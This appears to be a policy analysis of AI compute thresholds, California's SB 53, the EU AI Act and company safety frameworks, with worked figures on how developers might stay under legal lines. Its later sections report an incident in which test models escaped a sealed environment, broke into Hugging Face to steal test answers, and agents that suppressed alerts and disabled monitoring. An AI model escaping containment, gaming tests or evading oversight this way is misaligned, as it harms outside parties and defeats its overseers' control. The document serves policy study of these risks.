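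A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If 10,000 of them average 40% of their top speed for 30 days, they perform 1.03 × 10^25 operations. At 38%, they perform 9.8 × 10^24. As with the discount rate in the lease tests, a small change in an estimate can determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of this size costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

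The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token could train on 30 trillion tokens with 9 × 10^24 operations. A developer or outside estimator who counted all the parameters would get 1.8 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high.

### Where the lines are

The European Union's AI Act only presumes that models above its 10^25 threshold pose systemic risk. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering evidence such as the model's test results and number of users. It can adjust the threshold without a new law.

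The Commission's power to designate models works somewhat like a general anti-avoidance rule, because a developer that trims its training run to 9.9 × 10^24 operations can't be sure of escaping the duties. The deterrent effect depends on how often the Commission uses the power. The hypothetical developer that could save $20 million by spending $3 million on trimming would still expect to gain unless it put the chance of designation above 85%.

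Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set a separate test for companies that modify another developer's model. A company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier can use up to 10^25 without taking on those duties. If the modifier of a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

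California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted. Under the definitions published by the California Department of Technology, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definitions also set a separate category of "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding the revenue test by splitting into smaller companies.

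California's SB 53 places the heaviest duties on large developers, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures as California's law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's legislature narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, among other changes. California therefore needs a new statute to change its compute threshold. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. By the slowest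 of the estimates above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a third during that year.

### How a capable model ends up under a line

Developers have at least four ways to produce a capable model below a compute threshold. The table sorts them by the earlier test of whether the developer would have acted the same way under a different threshold.

| What keeps the count low | Obsolescence when | Structuring when |
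|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | the developer simply wants cheaper training | it uses the savings to stop just short of the line |
| Learning from a larger model's outputs | it wants a model that is cheap to run | it wants a lower count |
| More computation at use | longer reasoning is the best way to improve answers | it moves work out of training because of the line |
| Choices about what to count | new training methods don't fit the old definition | it rearranges the work so that less of it counts |

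Better algorithms are the clearest example of how compute thresholds become obsolete. If a training method needed a third as much compute, the 500-billion-parameter model in the first table would have the same abilities but fall well below California's threshold.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one, is harder to classify. A small model might use 9 × 10^24 operations in its own training, on 10 trillion tokens written by a 500-billion-parameter model. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^25 operations for the whole text. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic training data, which brings the small model's total to 1.9 × 10^25, over the European threshold. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. A Californian developer that trained the larger model itself may already be covered because of that model, so this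 gap is most useful to a company learning from another developer's model.

Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. If the same large model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a billion answers take 10^25 operations, none of which is training. Developers have good reasons to build models that reason for longer, so here the thresholds are mostly becoming outdated rather than being gamed. A developer could still choose a smaller training run and longer reasoning because only the training triggers duties.

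In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer then adjusts it to favour the better ones, so developers can dispute which operations count as training. Suppose the main run takes 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the attempts 0.15 × 10^26 and the adjustments 0.05 × 10^26, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A developer could argue that writing attempts is use, not training, and report 0.95 × 10^26, which would be self-serving interpretation. Paying a separate company to produce the attempts so that they looked like purchased data would be structuring.

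A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) pointed out that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold, including those of developers the law was not meant to cover. The legislature recognized that the law might also miss dangerous models. The bill's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

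### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

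McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also thought that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules.

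This is strong evidence that California's threshold no longer identifies the models it was meant to cover. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and most of one leading developer's new models were below the threshold. The law may still cover the company itself, because a developer needs only one model above 10^26 to be a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, noted that McCandlish's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that.

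The cause seems to be that the threshold is out of date. Cheaper training saves Anthropic money wherever the threshold is set, and the company has been asking for a lower one that would cover more of its own models. But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether training for any of them stopped just short of 10^26 operations.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it proposed a lower line in its Advanced AI Framework. Under the scope that Anthropic (2026) recommended there, duties would apply to a developer that

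- builds models requiring more than 10^25 operations to train, and
- earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also said that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. McCandlish argued in December that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds.

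David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the 10^25-operation threshold in October, after a draft federal bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. He said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that compliance costs would burden smaller firms and independent developers more, giving the best-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The same article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That estimate fits most of the year's Claude models poorly, although it may fit the largest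 models of other developers.

Sacks is right that many companies, including well-funded start-ups, can now afford a training run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million. But a start-up with $50 million of revenue and $100 million of research spending would have no duties under the June proposal, however large its model. His objection applies mainly to firms as they grow. Duties costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue from a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue, but 0.04% from one with $50 billion. Phasing the duties in by revenue would address his objection better than raising the compute threshold.

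Some start-ups might also face duties for models they did not train from scratch. California's definition counts the compute used for the original training run and for later modifications. A federal bill that copied this definition might cover a company that had lightly adapted Llama 3.1, since training the original model alone took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The European one-third test would exempt such a company.

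A lower threshold makes it harder for developers of the largest models to avoid duties by shrinking their training runs, an advantage neither side has emphasised. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can avoid duties at 10^26 by cutting the run by about 9%. To avoid duties at 10^25, it would have to cut the run by about 91%, and its model would no longer be competitive. Developers near 10^25 could still trim their runs, but their models would usually be less dangerous. This advantage will shrink as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. At the rates of progress estimated earlier, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets between seven months and two years of that progress.

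Anthropic's proposal applies only to developers above both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold, so a developer can escape by getting below either one, as Nvidia did when American chip limits required two tests. Developers would be more likely to reduce compute, because that would cost them much less than reducing revenue or research spending. "AI-derived" revenue is also harder to define than the gross revenue in California's test, because a company could attribute sales to advertising or software instead. The research-spending test would probably catch most large companies that tried this. It would also cover a heavily funded laboratory with no products yet, which California's revenue test does not cover.

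The draft bill also drew criticism from people who wanted stronger regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. A low threshold does little for safety if the duties it triggers are weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

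### Testing for bunching

No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately kept a model below a legal compute threshold. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so one could have done this without the public knowing.

California's current law gives developers only a modest incentive to keep a model just below the compute threshold. Most of its duties involve publishing documents and reporting incidents, which cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million. A company that already has one model above the threshold also saves little by keeping the next one below it. The incentive would be stronger for a company approaching the threshold for the first time, or under a law that required outside evaluation and let the government block releases.

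If developers had to disclose training compute for each model, researchers could look for bunching, as they have for leases and other quantities with thresholds. They would sort models into narrow bands of compute, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, and compare the counts just below and just above the threshold with the curve's predictions. Suppose the curve predicts six models in the band just below 10^26 and researchers find 14. Chance alone would produce a count that high about 0.4% of the time. Structuring should also leave a gap above the threshold, because the extra models below it would otherwise have been there. If no models appeared between 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26, developers would seem willing to give up as much as 23% of a run's compute to avoid the duties.

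If the threshold were becoming obsolete because algorithms had improved, models would shift to lower compute generally rather than cluster at 0.95 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement doesn't show which pattern occurred, because it gives the share of models below the threshold but not how far below they were.

There are few frontier models to count. If the curve predicts one model in a band and researchers find three, the evidence is weak, because chance would produce a count that high about 8% of the time. Researchers would probably have to pool data from several years and jurisdictions and account for technical change over that period.

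Developers may also plan training runs of just under 10^26 operations because they like round numbers, regardless of the law. Researchers should therefore check whether models also cluster below 10^27, where no such duties begin. A change in the law would provide better evidence. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the cluster moved there, a preference for round numbers could not explain the move. Researchers could also look at companies below the revenue threshold, which face lighter duties and should cluster less if the law causes the clustering.

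Disclosed figures would also need to be checked against chip-hours or electricity bills, because a developer can report 0.95 × 10^26 after trimming the run, leaving some reinforcement learning out of the total, or lying. All three produce the same cluster of reported figures just below 10^26, but only trimming the run is structuring.

### How California will review its definitions

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions. Those definitions are supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a principle, but only the numerical threshold binds developers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider. It must take similar thresholds elsewhere into account, which gives it a reason to look at Europe's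 10^25, and it must follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The other three criteria favour bright lines.

The department should prefer definitions that let developers find out early whether the law will cover them, if possible before they begin training. A developer can estimate training compute months in advance from its planned parameters and tokens, but it can't know a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute isn't completely predictable either, because later reinforcement learning adds to the count and might push a model over the threshold after release. Early knowledge also makes it easier to arrange training to stay under the threshold. A developer that knows it will be 5% over can change its plans before it has spent the money on training.

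The department must also aim for simpler determinations. A single compute threshold is simpler than a judgement about whether a model can do serious harm. But most changes that would close the gaps in a compute count would also complicate it, such as counting the compute a larger model uses to write training text, counting the compute used when the model runs, or adding capability tests. The aim of simplicity is therefore a reason to lower the threshold rather than improve what it measures, but a lower threshold would become obsolete in the same way.

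The last criterion is that people other than the developer should be able to verify whether the law covers a model. This counts against a broad test of dangerousness, because two honest reviewers could apply it to the same facts and disagree. Reviewers can check a training-compute figure, but only if they can see the records. Nesov had guessed that training recent Claude Opus models took compute equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, and cut the guess to about 25,000 after Anthropic's disclosure. If someone who follows the subject closely can be off by a factor of two, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model is above the 10^26 threshold.

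Companies that rent out computing power could independently check how much of it a developer used, since they know how many chips each customer used and for how long. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would have placed duties on these companies as well as on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 and New York's law place duties only on developers.

To make the threshold easier to verify, the department could also base it on revenue or test scores. Auditors already check the revenue of listed companies. Anyone with access to a released model can run a fixed set of tests on it, so outsiders could find a test-score threshold easier to check than one based on secret training records. However, a test-score threshold could not be applied until the model had been trained, and outsiders could not test a model that the developer used only internally.

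The criteria don't cover how easily a developer could restructure its work to fall outside a definition. The department could also consider that, as BIS could have done before it published its chip limits.

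## California's law and the safety frameworks companies write for themselves

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large frontier developers, defined by compute and revenue thresholds, to follow safety standards that they largely write themselves. Each must publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer decides where to set the capability thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one. When the bill was still a draft, analysts for the California Assembly noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans.

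The duty to report accidents is closer to a bright-line rule. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or the harm is catastrophic. Harm is catastrophic when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The July 2025 draft set the first threshold at 100 deaths.

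Developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals of incidents. Outsiders will therefore struggle to challenge a developer's decision that an accident didn't count as a reportable incident.

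### A million dollars per violation

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The invented developer that saved $20 million by testing thinly would still be $19 million ahead after paying the maximum for one violation, even if the state was certain to catch it. If a court found *n* violations, the deterrence inequality would become

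*p* × *n* × $1 million > $20 million.

| Chance of an adverse finding (*p*) | Maximum-penalty violations needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 20 |
| 50% | more than 40 |
| 10% | more than 200 |

SB 53 leaves open how to count violations. If a developer skipped 40 tests that it had promised in its framework, a court might find 40 violations or only one. The $1 million cap is also the same for companies of every size. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

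Some provisions do raise *p*. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate against them. The penalty for breaking a framework also does not require intent, so a developer cannot escape it by claiming an innocent mistake, as companies seem to have done with complicated accounting rules. A developer accused of making misleading statements about safety has an easier defence, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

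### Moving the threshold instead of the model

Nvidia had to redesign its chips to get below the government's limits, but a developer that finds its own safety threshold inconvenient can change the threshold. Suppose a developer's framework requires costly safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and its new model completes 54%. The developer could raise the threshold to 60% and release the model the next day. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the revised framework with a justification, although it must publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model. In the earlier notation, *R* is the cost of redrafting the framework, plus any embarrassment that follows.

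The legal duty to comply also makes precise promises risky, so a developer's lawyer would prefer vague ones. A developer that promises ten days of outside testing for each model breaks the law if it allows only nine. If it promises "appropriate" testing instead and allows two days, the state has to prove that two days was inappropriate.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets a company publicly set more ambitious goals without risking a penalty whenever it falls short, but the state may be unable to enforce the promises people know best.

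### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic and OpenAI had been revising their frameworks for about two years before California made such documents binding. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous and committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards were not ready. It also called for new tests at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its framework by finishing one set of tests three days late, a trivial breach. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one could lead to rushed, lower-quality testing.

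Anthropic made a change in May 2025 that is harder to dismiss. About a week before releasing its first model under the policy's third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the company for making the change so late.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if its rivals did not. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. That may well be right, but a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are pressing ahead, because that is when a company most wants to continue.

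OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. The company promised to release a model only if its rating was medium or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it reduced the levels to "High" and "Critical" and stopped tracking persuasion, which it planned to handle through its usage policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

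The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Even so, if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the requirements for all of them.

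Some revisions are sensible, since a test that every new model passes is no longer much use for judging danger. To tell obsolescence from gaming, a regulator could again ask whether the company would have changed the threshold if none of its models had been about to cross it. The regulator could also compare the dates of revisions with the dates of releases. If developers weakened their thresholds mostly in the weeks before a launch, that would be evidence of gaming, much like leases clustered at 89% of an asset's value.

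### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

In its safety report for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project said a High rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently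 for long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

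OpenAI wrote the requirement, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met it, whereas the tax practitioners who read evidence generously in experiments at least worked under a threshold that someone else had set. OpenAI may have always intended its reading of the requirement, but outsiders have no good way to check.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. The Attorney General could ask courts to read safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write clearly before a release. Some developers might respond by promising less. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating the complaint.

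### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in an environment meant to be sealed off. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026). This was specification gaming by the models themselves, since stolen answers would raise their scores without showing the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

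The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. It disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

Critics quickly asked whether the models had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

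Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at the Critical level. But he saw room for dispute, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was not "well-defended". OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical and said it was conducting a review.

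Read literally, OpenAI's promise to halt development lets the company resume once it has *specified* the safeguards a Critical model would need, which could happen long before it has built them.

The break-in also weakened OpenAI's defence of its earlier conduct. OpenAI had justified omitting safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex by saying the model lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier model, which was less capable.

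### Why the reporting duty did not apply

California had a law on reporting AI accidents, and hundreds of AI agents had just attacked another company. Yet the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What counts | The Hugging Face attack |
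|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this causes death or injury | no reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | control lost, but no reported death or injury |
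| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | arguable |

The kind and scale of harm therefore rule out the first three parts of the definition. The fourth requires no injury, but it depends on several judgements. The models certainly defeated OpenAI's controls, though exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, and it is debatable whether that included an escape. Someone would also have to decide whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. A worried official could have judged that the attack met every condition, so this part of the definition is a principle within what otherwise looks like a bright-line rule.

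The compute threshold could also have excluded the attack. If OpenAI had trained both models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the duty to report would not have covered them, because SB 53 only encourages reports about smaller models. Outsiders cannot check whether the models fell below the threshold without OpenAI's compute figures. But the first three definitions would have excluded the attack regardless of the models' compute.

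The stage of development is a less convincing explanation. SB 53 has no general exemption for unreleased models. It requires frameworks to cover internal use, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. The stage could matter indirectly, because a model arguably becomes a "frontier model" only after its training has passed 10^26 operations. A run planned at 1.5 × 10^26 would pass that threshold two-thirds of the way through. But one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already at or near release.

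This looks like a gap in the definition rather than avoidance. Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged its tests to stay outside the reporting rule, and it disclosed the attack anyway. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies successfully lobbied to weaken SB 53, and that lobbying could have affected which accidents count. But the final law was stricter than the July draft on the number of casualties.

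A definition based on actual harm also gives the state little information about near misses. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Suppose each of 80 such episodes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing reportable harm. There would be about a 92% chance (0.999^80) that none of them did, so the state would probably receive no reports unless some episodes met the deception test. A report under the harm test would come only after an accident had caused harm, too late to serve as a warning.

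### OpenAI's amendment and the state's lawsuit

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also proposed that the law cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the amendment would not require actual harm, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

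A definition limited to other companies' confidential data would also miss some serious incidents. In the November complaint, state lawyers allege that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI also reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The conduct reported in October might already count as deception under SB 53.

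OpenAI may have chosen narrow wording to keep minor faults out of the reports, which is a legitimate aim. But unlike the legislature, it already knew which of its own incidents the definition would cover. Before adopting a developer's definition, lawmakers could ask to see how it would classify that developer's past incidents.

The state turned to broader laws. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).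 The caption does not cite SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

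SB 53 made this approach possible by leaving other laws intact, so a company that meets its reporting rule can still face claims under those laws. The older laws act as a backstop, much like a general anti-avoidance rule in tax. Their weakness, as with such rules, is that a court will decide only afterwards what OpenAI should have done.

The remedies could be much larger than SB 53's penalties. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. If a court took back the $20 million that the invented developer saved and added a $5 million penalty, the developer would lose $25 million. Cutting the tests would still be worthwhile if the chance of losing in court was below 80%. Because that threshold is so high, an order restricting future testing may deter developers more than the money does.

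A state also needs access to evidence to enforce a broad law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If Bonta's account is accurate, then four months after the attack the state still could not see enough of the company's records to judge its conduct, even with formal legal powers.

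### The case for a light law

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that it was never meant to settle how safe a model must be. It replaced SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a later California Assembly analysis called the new approach "very light-touch". The legislature wanted information about the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, makes the fullest argument for this approach. It argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but that the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic and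 an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. An official list of required tests written in September 2025 would probably have needed several revisions by now.

Publishing the frameworks has also been useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because the framework was public. Before companies published such documents, an outsider who thought a release was reckless had no written promise to check it against.

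A narrow definition of an incident also spares officials many trivial reports. If a dozen developers each reported 80 losses of control, the Office of Emergency Services would have 960 cases to sort through and would need staff who could recognise the dangerous ones. The Carnegie writers want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents and to build a stronger system for evaluating models. They defend a flexible law only if somebody checks the companies' claims, and California had done little to set up such checks before the attack.

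### Auditors and state-set standards

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He also convened experts to recommend changes to the law and told agencies to speed up work on two new statutes. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

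These laws address a real shortage, since AI auditing is not a long-established profession. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Conflicts of interest may be one of those pitfalls, as they were in accounting, where Arthur Andersen approved some of Enron's worst accounting while being paid to advise on the same deals. A registry can exclude an evaluator with an obvious conflict of interest, but it can't remove the pressure on an evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income. The state could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all large developers.

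Auditors also need a standard to audit against. If an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass easily. Such an auditor is like the accountants who treated compliance with detailed rules as proof that a company's accounts were fair.

The recommendations that Newsom's office published on 18 November would change this. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also expand incident reporting, require plans for shutting models down and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A separate proposal would let the state cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

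State-set baselines would stop developers from escaping a requirement by rewriting it. Developers could still keep their own frameworks for risks the state hadn't anticipated, which would preserve much of the flexibility that SB 53's defenders value. The economic model of auditors supports a similar combination of a minimum that nobody can waive and judgement applied above it.

The state would still have to choose how to word the minimum. If it required a fixed score on a published test, developers would have a reason to train for the test. A duty to contain models "securely" would be harder to game, but OpenAI would presumably have said that its July test environment was secure. Independent testers could try to break out of the environment before the developer put a dangerous model in it, which would give "securely" a practical meaning without fixing a number. They would need to repeat these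 attempts as models improved.

The emergency shutdown power would also allow a penalty far larger than SB 53's fines. A company earning $50 billion a year from its models would lose about $137 million for each day the state kept them offline. But if a developer had only skipped a test or described one too favorably, officials would hesitate to interrupt a service that millions of people use. For ordinary breaches like these, developers would still weigh their savings against the $1 million maximum fine unless the legislature raised it.

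## Broad duties and regulators' judgement in the European Union and Washington

SB 53 let developers fill in the details of their own safety duties, and California did little to check what they wrote. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues had proposed a more demanding form of flexible law. Lawmakers would start with a broad duty, such as keeping the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. Regulators would have enough access to judge a developer's precautions and the authority to tell it when they were not good enough.

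Before deploying a new system, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside evaluators would test models for dangerous capabilities and check that companies had followed their own policies. Meanwhile, the government would hire people who could eventually judge safety cases themselves. A few requirements, such as a list of what developers must report about each model, could be specific from the start, and others would become more specific as good practice emerged.

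The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

1. Nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well yet, and they are changing quickly.
2. Many safety practices are still immature.
3. Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
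7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If any of these is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, with in-house experts writing concrete rules first and the regulator moving towards principles later. That order suits a government that already has experts and knows which precautions work.

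### Incentives and expertise since 2024

The fourth and fifth assumptions matter most for gaming. Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether the fourth favoured principles or rules, since a company with poor incentives might choose a weak way of meeting a principle but might also treat a rule as a box to tick.

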